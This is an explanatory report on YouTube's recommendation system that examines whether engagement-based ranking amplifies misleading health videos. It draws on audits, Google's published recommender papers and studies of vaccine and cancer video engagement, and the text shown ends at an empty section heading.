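# YouTube's recommendation algorithm and misleading health videos: how amplification could work and how audits measure it

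## YouTube's recommendations, health videos and the audits that test them

YouTube, Google's video-sharing site, holds billions of videos. Its recommender system is software that selects and orders videos for each user by predicting what that person will click on, watch and enjoy. From 2018 on, journalists, a former YouTube engineer and members of the US Congress accused this system of spreading misleading health content, meaning health claims that contradict the scientific consensus or lack evidence. YouTube has answered that its system does not favour such videos, and since 2019 it has worked to recommend fewer of them. Researchers have tried to check the system from outside the company, often with automated accounts that watch videos and record what YouTube offers next. They collected most of their data on health videos between 2019 and 2022.

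### Where YouTube chooses videos

YouTube selects videos for viewers in four places. One is the home feed, the page that appears when someone opens the site or the app. It mixes personal recommendations with news and with videos from channels the viewer subscribes to. According to YouTube, it relies mainly on watch history, the record of videos an account has watched. If watch history is off and the account has no significant past viewing, the page shows no recommendations, only a search bar and a menu. Researchers can therefore learn little about what the home feed offers viewers with no viewing history.

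The up-next list appears next to a video while it plays and is based mainly on that video. Search results are based on the words a viewer types. The Shorts feed plays vertical videos of under three minutes one after another, and the viewer watches each one or swipes it away.

The system personalises recommendations by comparing each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. In a 2021 post, YouTube gave the example of a tennis fan who might be recommended jazz videos, despite never having watched one, because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. YouTube said in the same post that recommendations drive more viewing than either search or subscriptions.

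YouTube does not apply the same rules everywhere it shows videos. When it promised in January 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos (its name for videos that come close to breaking its rules), it added that they could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's own subscribers. A finding about search results is therefore weak evidence about the up-next list, and vice versa.

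### YouTube as a source of health information

In a Pew survey of 5,022 US adults between February and June 2025, 84% said they ever use YouTube, according to a summary in HispanicAd's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025).

It is harder to tell how many people use YouTube for health information, since most pollsters ask about social media as a whole. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 60% use social media for health information or advice at least occasionally, 31% at least monthly and 16% every day. Of those who use it this way, 36% follow up with a doctor or other health professional most or all of the time. Gao and Windett (2026) point out in *Political ideology, sociodemographic factors, and social media health information engagement* that the US government's own survey on health communication did not record which platform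 people used in its 2024 questions.

The best recent figures on the use of YouTube for health information come from a commercial survey of January 2026. EMARKETER's *Nearly half of US social media users think health content is inaccurate* reports that 31% of Americans who look for health information online typically use social media to do it. EMARKETER's *YouTube videos from clinicians frequently include weak health claims* reports that 66% of the people who use social media for health information turn to YouTube, up from 52.9% a year earlier. Multiplied together, the 31% and 66% suggest that about a fifth of Americans who look for health information online use YouTube for it.

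Those surveys count people who look for health information, but recommendations also reach people who don't. In a July 2025 KFF poll, seven in ten adults who said they never use social media to find health information still reported seeing something about weight loss, diet or nutrition there in the past month. Among all adults, about 38% reported seeing content about vaccines.

### What misleading health content looks like

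In February 2019, BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Is Still Recommending Medical Misinformation, Despite Lawmakers’ Concerns* described a video in which a mother, Shanna Cartmell, explains that she stopped vaccinating her children after reading a book that named leukaemia as a side effect of vaccines. She urges parents to wait unless they are completely certain that their child will be safe. The video had 201,000 views at the time. A 2017 study had instead associated vaccination with a lower risk of leukaemia. Cartmell does not appear to be trying to deceive anyone, but her personal story rests on a false medical claim.

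Other videos promise a cure. YouTube gives the claim that orange juice can cure cancer as an example of health misinformation. Pasadena Now reported that in 2020 Congressman Adam Schiff wrote to the company about videos suggesting that drinking bleach might cure COVID-19.

Many videos are harder to classify as misleading. Researchers writing in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* graded 309 videos about cancer or diabetes from June 2025, all by physicians, pharmacists or other clinicians. EMARKETER reported that about 63% received the lowest grade for evidence because the speakers relied on anecdote, personal experience or unsupported claims. A doctor's advice can be sound and still receive that grade. Whether such a video counts as misleading depends on the researcher's definition, and so does the share of misleading videos that a study finds.

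### How the accusation arose

Complaints about YouTube's recommendations began with politics. In "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", published in *The New York Times* in March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube had started to suggest white supremacist and Holocaust denial videos to her after she watched recordings of Donald Trump's rallies. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a second account, YouTube suggested left-wing conspiracy videos. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Tufekci proposed a commercial explanation: Google earns more the longer people stay, and the algorithm apparently recommended more extreme content than people started with because it kept them watching.

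Tufekci's main source was Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on the recommender. Google dismissed him in 2013, citing his performance; he says the reason was that he had pushed too hard for changes. Chaslot helped *The Wall Street Journal* with an investigation which found that people who searched for information on the flu vaccine were recommended anti-vaccination conspiracy videos. In a July 2019 WIRED essay, *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, he wrote that one of his main tasks in 2010 and 2011 had been to increase the time people spent on the site, and that viewers were spending 700 million hours a day on videos the algorithm recommended. However, Chaslot had worked on an earlier version of the system. Tufekci's own evidence came from her browsing, and she conceded that good data was hard to find.

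In January 2019, BuzzFeed News reporters searched YouTube for "nancy pelosi speech" on an account with no history and followed the suggestions. Fortune (2019) reported that they started at a BBC clip and reached videos about the QAnon conspiracy theory ten videos later. At the same time, YouTube promised to reduce recommendations of borderline videos. It named three kinds, including promotions of phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, and expected the change to affect less than one percent of the content on the site.

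The argument then turned to health as measles spread in the United States. Health authorities counted 1,249 cases between 1 January and 1 October 2019, the most in any year since 1992, and 89% of the patients were unvaccinated or had no known vaccination status. Schiff wrote to Google in February 2019 that YouTube was recommending messages that discouraged parents from vaccinating their children. Bhatia (2019), Google's head of public policy, replied that the January change would cover certain types of anti-vaccination videos and that YouTube would steer viewers of vaccination videos towards authoritative sources.

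The outbreaks made the accusation urgent, but they are weak evidence for it. Three quarters of the cases belonged to two related outbreaks in Orthodox Jewish communities in and around New York. In *National Update on Measles Cases and Outbreaks*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2019) attributed those outbreaks to low vaccination coverage in a dense, close-knit population and to travellers who repeatedly brought the virus in. They said vaccination campaigns should counter misinformation, but named no platform.

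During the pandemic, complaints about YouTube grew from videos on childhood vaccines to include videos that tied COVID-19 to 5G phone masts or called the virus engineered. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that the United States had 6,943 confirmed measles cases in 2026 by 3 December, about three times the total for 2025, and that the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's measles elimination status on 17 November. The rise makes it more important to know whether YouTube's recommendations amplify misleading health videos, but the case counts don't show whether they do.

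### Why outsiders run audits

BuzzFeed News ran three rounds of searches within a week in February 2019 and got different recommendations each time, which shows how little a few searches can establish. On 14 February, its reporters searched for questions such as "are vaccines safe" in fresh sessions with no personal data. The top result was from a professional medical source in a little over two thirds of the searches, and the recommendations that followed those videos were mostly for a popular celebrity doctor. On 18 February they ran 16 searches, and every time the follow-up recommendations were for anti-vaccination videos, even after a clip from a children's hospital. On 19 and 20 February they ran 25 more. The anti-vaccination channel that had appeared in all 16 earlier searches was gone, replaced mostly by entertainment videos.

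In an algorithm audit, researchers systematically query a system from outside, many times and under controlled conditions, and infer from the answers how it behaves. *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, 2020) was one of the first audits of YouTube for misinformation and used data from mid-2019. The researchers created more than 150 Google accounts. They gave some of them a watch history of only videos that promoted misinformation on a topic, only neutral videos or only debunking videos, and then recorded what each account received. The accounts collected 56,475 videos, 2,943 of them distinct, and the researchers labelled each distinct video by hand. Because the accounts differed in known ways, the researchers could trace differences in recommendations to differences in viewing.

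YouTube could answer many of the same questions from its own records, and it does publish some figures. In 2021 it reported that viewing of borderline content that came from its recommendations was well below 1% of all consumption. Outsiders cannot check this figure because YouTube decides which videos count as borderline and keeps the records of who watched what. Critics have grown impatient with this. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compiled a list of press reports about YouTube and the company's replies, and headed an entry for February 2021 "We already 'fixed' this. Also, trust us".

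Audits that use automated accounts don't measure which recommended videos people would choose to watch. The accounts click according to a script, whereas a person offered an anti-vaccination video may ignore it.

### Five claims that people often confuse

Critics and defenders of YouTube are often arguing about different claims. The evidence is relevant to five of them, and a study can establish one without settling the others.

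- Misleading health videos exist on YouTube. Hardly anyone disputes this. Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez (2021) reviewed 69 studies of health misinformation on social media from before March 2019 and found it in about 43% of posts on vaccines and 30% of posts on medical treatments. These are figures for prevalence, the share of misleading items in the sets that researchers collected, across several platforms. An item that nobody saw weighs as much in them as one with a million views.

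- YouTube recommends them. The 16 searches of February 2019 are enough to show that this happened. How often it happens is another matter, and the answer depends on the denominator. YouTube's figure of below 1% covers all viewing, music and sport included, so it is compatible with a high share among the suggestions that a worried parent sees after a search about vaccines.

- Watching them brings more of them. Hussein and colleagues found this for conspiracy theories about 9/11, aircraft trails, the moon landing and a flat earth. Vaccines were the exception. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccination videos got debunking videos among their recommendations, but more anti-vaccination videos in their search results. That pattern fits the promise that Google had made to Schiff a few months earlier, though an audit at a single point in time cannot show that the promise caused it.

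- Recommendations lead ordinary viewers to them. This is the "rabbit hole", a chain that runs step by step from an ordinary video to a misleading or extreme one. Reporters who accept each suggestion in turn can show that such a chain is open. Only data on real viewers can show how many people follow it. YouTube argued in 2021 that independent research had found no steering towards extreme content, but the viewing habits it cited were for news and politics.

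- The algorithm shows more of them than viewers would otherwise see. This is amplification, and it has no meaning until someone says what "otherwise" stands for: a feed in order of date, the results of the viewer's own searches, an account with no history. YouTube has published one comparison of this sort. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time on those that reached them as recommendations from channels to which they did not subscribe. So the earlier system had been giving such videos far more viewing time than the changed one did. YouTube did not report how much of that time viewers made up by finding the videos in other ways, or what share of it concerned health.

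## How YouTube chooses which videos to show

Most of what outsiders know about YouTube's recommender comes from the people who build it. Since 2016, engineers at Google and YouTube have published several papers on its design, and executives have described it in posts and interviews. The engineers explain the structure in detail but leave out the numbers that determine how much each signal counts. Each paper covers only part of the system, as it was around the time of writing.

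### Candidate generation: from millions of videos to hundreds

YouTube has tens of milliseconds to choose among millions of videos when someone opens it, too little time to examine each one closely. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a design that splits the work between two neural networks. The candidate generation network cuts the library to a few hundred videos that might suit the viewer. The ranking network then scores these using much more information about the viewer and each video, and YouTube shows the highest scorers.

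Covington and colleagues treated candidate generation as a prediction task: given what a person has watched and searched for, which of a million videos will that person watch next? The network turns the viewer's 50 most recent watches and 50 most recent searches, along with details such as age, gender, region and device, into a list of 256 numbers (a vector). Every video has a vector of the same length. The predicted probability that the viewer watches video *i* is

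P(i) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

where u is the viewer's vector and vᵢ is the video's. The product vᵢ · u is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The sum below the line runs over all the videos, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the vectors so that the videos people went on to watch receive higher probabilities. Videos with the same audience therefore end up with similar vectors, which is why a tennis fan may see jazz on the home feed. In this version a video's vector depended on who watched it and what else they watched. The network did not process the video's pictures, sound or words.

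The engineers did not discuss health, but their choice of training data matters for health videos. They trained the network on completed views rather than likes or survey answers, because views are far more plentiful. They gave each user the same number of training examples so that a small group of heavy viewers could not dominate. They also included views of YouTube videos on other websites, so that the system could quickly recommend videos people had discovered elsewhere. Views of a video on a blog for vaccine sceptics therefore become training examples, just as views from the home feed do.

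The network also performed much better when the engineers trained it to predict a viewer's next video than when they trained it to predict a random one from the viewer's history. They explained that people often start with the most popular artists in a genre and then move on to smaller niches. A network that learns such sequences will tend to suggest niche videos after popular ones. That could explain why the jogging videos Tufekci watched led to videos about ultramarathons. The system would not need to favor extreme content if it had learned from earlier viewers who made the same move.

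### Ranking by expected watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that drew clicks. To show why clicks were a poor guide, YouTube later gave the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon highlights and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 the company began to use watch time as well, and views immediately fell by 20%. In a post that year, YouTube described the result as "less clicking, more watching". It interpreted longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and said it also gave the site's partners more opportunities to earn revenue.

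Covington and colleagues built watch time into the ranking network by altering a standard model for predicting clicks. That model, logistic regression, learns the odds of a click: the probability that a viewer clicks divided by the probability that the viewer doesn't. The engineers changed how much each training example counts. An occasion on which YouTube showed a video and nobody clicked counts once. An occasion that led to a click counts in proportion to the time the viewer then spent watching. If YouTube shows a video N times and gets k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the model learns

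odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N gives

odds = E[T] / (1 − p)

where p is the click rate, k/N, and E[T] is the average watch time per showing, with zero for every showing that nobody clicked. When p is small, 1 − p is close to one and the odds are almost equal to the expected watch time. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) puts the click rate in YouTube's system at around 0.01, which makes the error about 1%. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives the same result for a single prediction: the weighting multiplies the odds that a given viewer will click by the watch time.

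Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. Video A has a striking thumbnail, but viewers leave after a minute. Fewer people click on Video B, but they watch for ten minutes.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 40 | 10 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 10 |
| Odds of a click | 40 / 960 = 0.042 | 10 / 990 = 0.010 |
| Odds weighted by minutes watched | 40 / 960 = 0.042 | 100 / 990 = 0.101 |
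| Actual minutes watched per showing | 0.040 | 0.100 |

A model that predicted clicks would score Video A four times as high as Video B. The weighted model ranks Video B first, and the odds it predicts are close to the actual minutes watched per showing. The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. At a click rate of 10%, the odds overstate expected watch time by about 11%, so the method slightly favours videos that many people click on.

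Watch time is biased toward long videos, which can collect more minutes than short ones that people like just as much. It also doesn't measure why people kept watching.

### Combining engagement with satisfaction

According to the 2016 paper, YouTube rarely learns directly whether a viewer was satisfied. In April 2019, Fortune quoted a spokeswoman as saying that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Surveyed viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube counts their viewing time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Because few people answer, the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have rated videos, and it checks the predictions against answers held back from training.

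A video can satisfy viewers without being accurate. YouTube acknowledged this in 2021, when it wrote that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore demotes borderline videos regardless of their predicted ratings.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the network that ranked videos for YouTube's up-next list. For each of a few hundred candidates, the network predicted engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. These goals can conflict, since a video may attract many clicks and few likes. If one network learns all of them, improving one prediction may worsen another. The engineers therefore used several smaller networks, called experts, that all process the same information. For each goal, a separate component sets how much weight each expert gets.

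The system then multiplies the predictions into a single score, using weights that engineers set by hand. These weights can change which video ranks first. Suppose the network predicts six minutes of viewing for one video, with a 50% chance of a high rating, and four minutes for another, with an 80% chance. If the score is simply minutes times chance, the second video ranks higher, with 3.2 to the first video's 3.0. If the engineers give minutes more weight by squaring them, the first video ranks higher, with 18 to 12.8. Zhao and colleagues did not publish the weights they used.

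Zhao and colleagues also addressed a flaw in the training data. People tend to click on the video at the top of a list because it is at the top. A network trained on raw clicks will therefore rank the top videos higher, keep them there, and collect more clicks that seem to confirm the ranking. The researchers added a small side network that estimates how much of a click comes from the video's position. During training, the system adds this network's output to that of the main network. When the system ranks new candidates, it leaves position out, so a video gets less credit for having been at the top before. YouTube's engineers thus recognised that their recommender could reinforce its own choices. Their correction addresses one way this happens, but it doesn't help a video that YouTube never showed.

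### Rewarding what viewers do later

Most of these methods learn from one choice at a time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), also at Google, treated recommendation as a series of choices in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Each action was a video recommendation, and its reward depended on what the viewer did over the following hours as well as on that video. A recommendation followed by hours of viewing could therefore receive a higher reward than one after which the viewer left.

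The system had to learn from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, and those records contain more examples of the videos that were shown more often, whatever their merits. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each recorded example by π/β, where π is the probability that the new system would recommend the video to that viewer and β the probability that the old one did. If the old system showed a video to one such viewer in 1,000 and the new one would show it to one in 100, each recorded view counts ten times.

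A further correction accounts for the fact that YouTube shows a list of videos rather than one. If the system fills K places by independent draws, a video with probability π appears somewhere in the list with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. The slope of that expression gives the multiplier for each example:

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With ten places, the multiplier is about 9 for a video with a 1% probability and about 0.02 for one with a 50% probability. The system therefore stops raising the probability of a video that is almost certain to appear anyway, which leaves room for other videos.

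Of the published designs, this design is closest to the mechanism that critics suspect, in which YouTube gains by drawing people into longer sessions. But the reward depends on how much people watch, so a long evening of cooking videos could produce as much reward as one of conspiracy theories. Chen and colleagues did not test how the method affected the spread of misleading videos.

Their work was cited years later in *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) as an early step towards what was then YouTube's best candidate generator.

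### Video codes and language models

The older designs identify each video by an arbitrary number and learn a vector for it from its viewers. A new video has hardly any viewers, so its vector carries little information. Google's newer designs replace the number with a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes that describes the video's content.

He and colleagues explained how YouTube makes these codes. One network turns a video's text, pictures and sound into a vector. The system compares that vector with a list of 2,048 reference vectors and records the number of the closest one. It then subtracts that reference vector from the video's vector, compares the remainder with a list of 1,024, and repeats the process with a list of 512, and so on. A video's code might begin 1203, 87, 441. The early numbers describe the video roughly and the later ones add detail, so similar videos share the beginnings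 of their codes.

The codes start from a video's content but also depend on viewing habits. He and colleagues trained the system to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together. With this extra training, the model's ten best guesses included the video a person actually chose 14.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% without it.

*IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial that uses YouTube's ranking model as one of its two main cases, reports that such codes improve recommendations of new items. The model can use the record of older videos with similar codes to recommend a new upload to their viewers immediately. This should apply to an anti-vaccination video as much as to a recipe video, unless another part of the system demotes it.

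PLUM itself uses the codes as words. He and colleagues started with a version of Gemini, Google's language model, and added the video codes to its vocabulary. They then trained it on equal numbers of two kinds of example. One kind consisted of watch histories, which list the videos a person watched, their channels and how much of each the person saw. The other paired each code with the video's title, description and automatic transcript. After that, they trained the model to take a viewer's history and current situation and write out the code of the next video the person clicked on. The quantity that training minimises is

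L = − Σₜ r(user, video) · log P(codeₜ | context, history, earlier codes)

P is the probability the model assigns to each successive number in the code. The factor r makes some clicks count more than others. He and colleagues called it a "handcrafted reward signal" but gave no formula, so its details are unknown, like the 2019 weights. They used r to decide which clicks to include in the training data. To make recommendations, the model generates several likely codes, and the system looks up the corresponding videos among billions. Fewer than 5% of the codes match no video.

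PLUM spread its suggestions over many more videos than YouTube's best existing candidate generator. The number of different videos that made up 95% of what it showed was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13 times as high for Shorts. People clicked on PLUM's long videos 1.42 times as often and watched a larger fraction of each one, but spent 28% less time per view, which suggests that the videos were shorter.

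YouTube also tested PLUM live by adding its suggestions to the pool of candidates. Compared with giving the older model the same number of extra places, this raised views of long videos by 0.80% and views of Shorts by 0.39%. A measure of satisfaction, which the researchers did not define, rose by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts. The researchers did not report which subjects gained, so it is unclear whether the wider spread brought more obscure health videos to viewers.

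By October 2025, PLUM was choosing candidates for both long videos and Shorts on several of YouTube's main pages, so audits from 2019 to 2022 tested a system that found candidates differently. He and colleagues left the use of PLUM for ranking to future work. At an investor conference in May 2026, Mohan credited a "deep investment in Gemini" for improvements in recommendations but did not specify which stage used it, according to Alphabet's transcript *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube* (2026). Snapchat and Spotify have also adopted PLUM's approach to finding candidates, as described in *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) and *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026).

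Viewers in the United States can also type a description of what they want to watch and have AI build a feed from it, as Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* reported in May 2026. The feature works only for people who leave their watch and search histories on, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

### How much viewing comes from recommendations

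Critics often cite the figure that recommendations drive 70% of viewing on YouTube. It comes from Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who gave it at the CES technology fair in January 2018. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018) reported it as a share of watch time, not views. Quartz reported it alongside YouTube's total of one billion hours watched a day, and 70% of that total is the 700 million hours that Chaslot cited in 2019.

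The CNET story gives the figure as "more than 70 percent" in the version VideoNuze reproduced and "more than 75 percent" in the copy CBS News ran. None of the reports explains what YouTube counted as a recommendation, so it is unclear whether the figure included, for example, home feed videos from channels that people already subscribed to, which many would have watched anyway.

YouTube does not appear to have published a newer figure. In its 2021 post, it said only that recommendations account for more viewing than search or subscriptions. The 70% figure is nearly nine years old and predates both the demotion of borderline videos and the Shorts feed. It also covers all viewing on the site, so the share for health videos could be higher or lower.

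### What YouTube has not published

The most important gap is the weights. In September 2026, a YouTube employee interviewed Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, on one of its own channels. According to PPC Land, Beaupré said that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own, and that the weights differ between people and even for the same person at different times. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may matter more on a phone, where the button is easier to press. He said the overall aim is long-term value to the viewer, measured by whether people come back and feel that YouTube was worth their time. He gave no data to support these claims. If he is right, YouTube has no single list of weights to publish, but it could still publish the method that produces them.

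The weights also differ from one part of the site to another. Social Media Today quoted YouTube as saying that the home feed and the up-next list "each have their own ranking models". Beaupré added that people most often watch channels they subscribe to in the up-next list. If YouTube still exempts recommendations to subscribers from its demotion of borderline videos, the exemption applies where subscribers most often watch those channels.

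YouTube can change the signals or overrule them at any time. In June 2026 it replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, which removed one way viewers could object to a video. In October, *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content* (Romero, 2026) reported a rule that keeps unoriginal videos out of Shorts recommendations. YouTube has not published how much a demotion lowers a video's score, so outsiders cannot calculate how popular a borderline video must be to overcome it.

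A company can release its code and still withhold these numbers. The social network X published its recommender's source code in January 2026 with the weights blacked out.

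## Why ranking by engagement could favour misleading health videos

Critics rarely accuse YouTube of wanting to spread false health claims. They argue that a system built to hold people's attention will favour such claims as a side effect. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. YouTube ranks videos mainly by predicted engagement.
2. Misleading health videos earn more engagement than accurate videos of similar reach.
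3. Satisfaction signals and quality rules do not cancel that advantage.
4. So YouTube shows misleading health videos more than it otherwise would.

### How much engagement counts

YouTube keeps its ranking weights secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether engagement still counts for more than satisfaction. Engagement probably counts for a lot, because few viewers answer surveys, whereas every viewer leaves a record of clicks and viewing time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, argue that engagement remains the main target of ranking on social media for this reason. The two measures also overlap, since YouTube's engineers treated likes, which are a form of engagement, as a sign of satisfaction. A misleading video that attracts many likes could therefore score higher on both measures.

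### Whether misleading videos earn more engagement

Most of the evidence concerns vaccines. *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* (Wawrzuta, Jaworski and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies published between 2015 and 2019. Twelve of these compared the popularity of anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine posts on various platforms. Anti-vaccine posts were more popular in eight, pro-vaccine posts in two, and the other two showed no difference.

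On YouTube, anti-vaccine videos had an advantage in likes more often than in views. Viewers liked anti-vaccine videos more than pro-vaccine ones in four of the review's six YouTube studies. There was no difference in the other two, which covered 35 and 175 videos. Only four of the six studies compared views. Anti-vaccine videos had more views in a study of 560 Italian videos, fewer in a study of 123 Italian videos, and about as many as pro-vaccine videos in the other two. *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* (Tang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which anti-vaccine videos drew both more views and more likes.

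For *Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content*, Tizzani and Mejova (2026) searched YouTube every day from November 2024 to May 2025 for new English-language videos about vaccination, and tracked 7,213 of them. They used a language model to label each video's stance from excerpts of its transcript. The model's labels matched the researchers' own on 82.5% of a test sample.

The median strongly anti-vaccine video had 1,065 views, compared with 135 for the median strongly pro-vaccine video. Strongly anti-vaccine videos typically received 5.8 likes per 100 views, compared with 2.0 for strongly pro-vaccine videos. With so few views, one or two likes can change a video's rate a lot.

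The gap in likes almost vanished when Tizzani and Mejova used a statistical model that adjusted for each channel's size and activity. The odds of a like were only 1.8% higher for strongly anti-vaccine videos than for neutral ones, and the odds for strongly pro-vaccine videos were the same as for neutral ones or slightly lower. Channel size cannot explain the change, because it had little effect on likes in the model. The data therefore suggest that anti-vaccine videos get more likes per view, but it is unclear how many more.

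The evidence is weaker for other health subjects. In *The Quality of Evidence of and Engagement With Video Medical Claims*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence for claims in clinicians' videos on cancer and diabetes. These are the grades EMARKETER reported. Views did not differ significantly between the four grades. After the researchers adjusted for topic, channel size, age and length, videos with the weakest evidence had 35% more views than those with the strongest. The 95% confidence interval ran from no difference to 81% more.

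That result does not show that popularity rises as evidence weakens. The two middle grades also had more views than the top grade, by 41% and 90%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Likes per view did not differ between grades. Kang and colleagues excluded videos with fewer than 10,000 views, so they could not compare less-watched videos.

*Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies and described a "quality–popularity paradox", in which better videos tend to have fewer views. In one study of breast cancer videos, those from organisations scored higher than those from blogs but had a median of 163,454 views, compared with 327,488 for the blogs. In a study of videos on nutrition for children with cancer, higher scores went with fewer views per day (correlations of −0.36 to −0.40). Videos on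 radioactive iodine treatment only partly fit this pattern, since the best had the fewest views but the middling ones had the most. The scoring systems mostly measure clear sourcing and good presentation, so a low score does not mean that a video is false.

### Why view counts are poor evidence

Even if misleading videos consistently got more views, that would not show that they are more engaging, because views depend partly on what YouTube recommends. If the recommender shows one video ten times as often as another, that video will collect more views even if people find the two equally interesting. Using those views to explain why the recommender favours the video would be circular. YouTube has also demoted borderline videos since 2019, so an anti-vaccine video may have few views even if people find it very engaging.

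Lists of the most-viewed videos don't show whether a misleading video gets more views than a comparable accurate one, because they also depend on how many videos of each kind people uploaded. Their results also differ. Tizzani and Mejova cite a study in which 65.5% of the 87 most-viewed videos on vaccine safety discouraged vaccination. *YouTube as a Source of Influenza Vaccine Information in Spanish* examined the 100 most-viewed Spanish-language videos on the flu vaccine from 2015 to 2020 and found that 65% were positive and 16% negative.

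Views also vary with a video's length and category. *Content and Engagement Trends in COVID-19 YouTube Videos* (Thakur, Hartel and colleagues, 2025) analysed 9,325 videos from January 2023 to October 2024. Long videos in the "people and blogs" category averaged 209,114 views, while medium-length news and politics videos averaged 51,309. If anti-vaccine creators prefer the more popular formats, their videos will get more views whatever they claim.

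Likes per view are a better measure, since showing a video more often doesn't necessarily raise its rate of likes. But the rate depends on who watches. In Tizzani and Mejova's sample, 40% of the comments on strongly anti-vaccine videos agreed with the video and 19% disagreed. For strongly pro-vaccine videos, 24% agreed and 36% disagreed. Anti-vaccine videos may collect more likes because they mostly reach people who already agree with them.

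The argument depends on how long the same people would watch each video if YouTube showed both equally often. YouTube can measure that, but outsiders cannot, because YouTube does not publish how often it shows each video or how long people watch.

### Whether satisfaction signals and quality rules cancel the advantage

Suppose YouTube has to rank an accurate video about cancer screening and a misleading one claiming that a juice cures cancer. The numbers in this table are invented.

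| | Accurate video | Misleading video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 4% | 5% |
| Minutes watched per click | 5 | 6 |
| Score by watch time alone (minutes per showing) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a high rating | 80% | 60% |
| Score with satisfaction (minutes × chance of a high rating) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Score after a 50% penalty for borderline videos | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The misleading video scores 50% higher than the accurate one on watch time alone. The satisfaction term narrows this lead, but would reverse it only if the misleading video's chance of a high rating fell below 53%. The penalty puts the accurate video first.

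A 25% penalty would put the accurate video first for the general audience, by 0.16 to 0.135, but might not for people who already believe in the juice. Their chance of rating the misleading video highly might be 90%, which would raise its score to 0.27 before the penalty and leave it at 0.20 after. The misleading video would still rank ahead of the accurate one, even if believers rated the accurate video as highly as everyone else. A penalty also has no effect if YouTube fails to recognise the video as borderline.

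Early evidence on vaccine videos suggests that YouTube's rules can outweigh an engagement advantage in search results, but less reliably in recommendations. In November 2019, Tang and colleagues collected videos through YouTube's public data service, which doesn't use watch history, and followed their recommendations for three steps. Starting from searches for anti-vaccine phrases such as "vaccine kills", they reached 40 vaccine videos, of which 35 were pro-vaccine. Starting from videos about vaccine conspiracies, they reached 70 vaccine videos, of which 36 were anti-vaccine.

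*Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* cites a later study in which pro-vaccine videos outnumbered anti-vaccine ones by 65% to 20%. However, vaccines are a favourable test for YouTube, because Google had promised Congress that it would act on misleading vaccine videos. Misleading videos about diets or supplements may have been subject to weaker rules.

### How a small lead can grow

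A recommender learns from what people do with the videos it shows them. If the first viewers of a new video click on it and keep watching, the system predicts that similar people will do the same and shows it to more of them. Their clicks then become further training data.

In a simple, invented case, people watch one video 10% longer per showing than another. YouTube starts by showing both equally often, then divides each new round of showings in proportion to the total time people spent watching each video in the previous round. It shows the first video 1.1 times as often as the second after one round, and 2.6 times as often after ten.

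In YouTube's published designs, the ranking network predicts watch time per showing, so a video does not score higher merely because YouTube has shown it many times. The candidate generation network is more likely to favour videos that YouTube has already shown often, because it was trained on completed views, and a video with more views supplied more examples.

The loop works the same way for accurate videos. It would favour misleading ones only if they started with an advantage, such as more appealing titles or an audience that arrives from other websites.

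The loop also affects what people make, because creators can see which of their videos do well and have a financial reason to make more like them. *Visual Authority and the Rhetoric of Health Misinformation* (Zarei, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) examined 152 health-advice videos from YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The sample started from influencers known for anti-vaccine claims and included only accounts with large followings. Videos that used fear or urgency were more likely than others to ask viewers to share or subscribe (68% against 30%) and to promote products or links (61% against 39%). This is consistent with creators using fear to build an audience and sell to it, but the study did not test whether frightening videos earned more engagement.

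### When engagement differs from what people want

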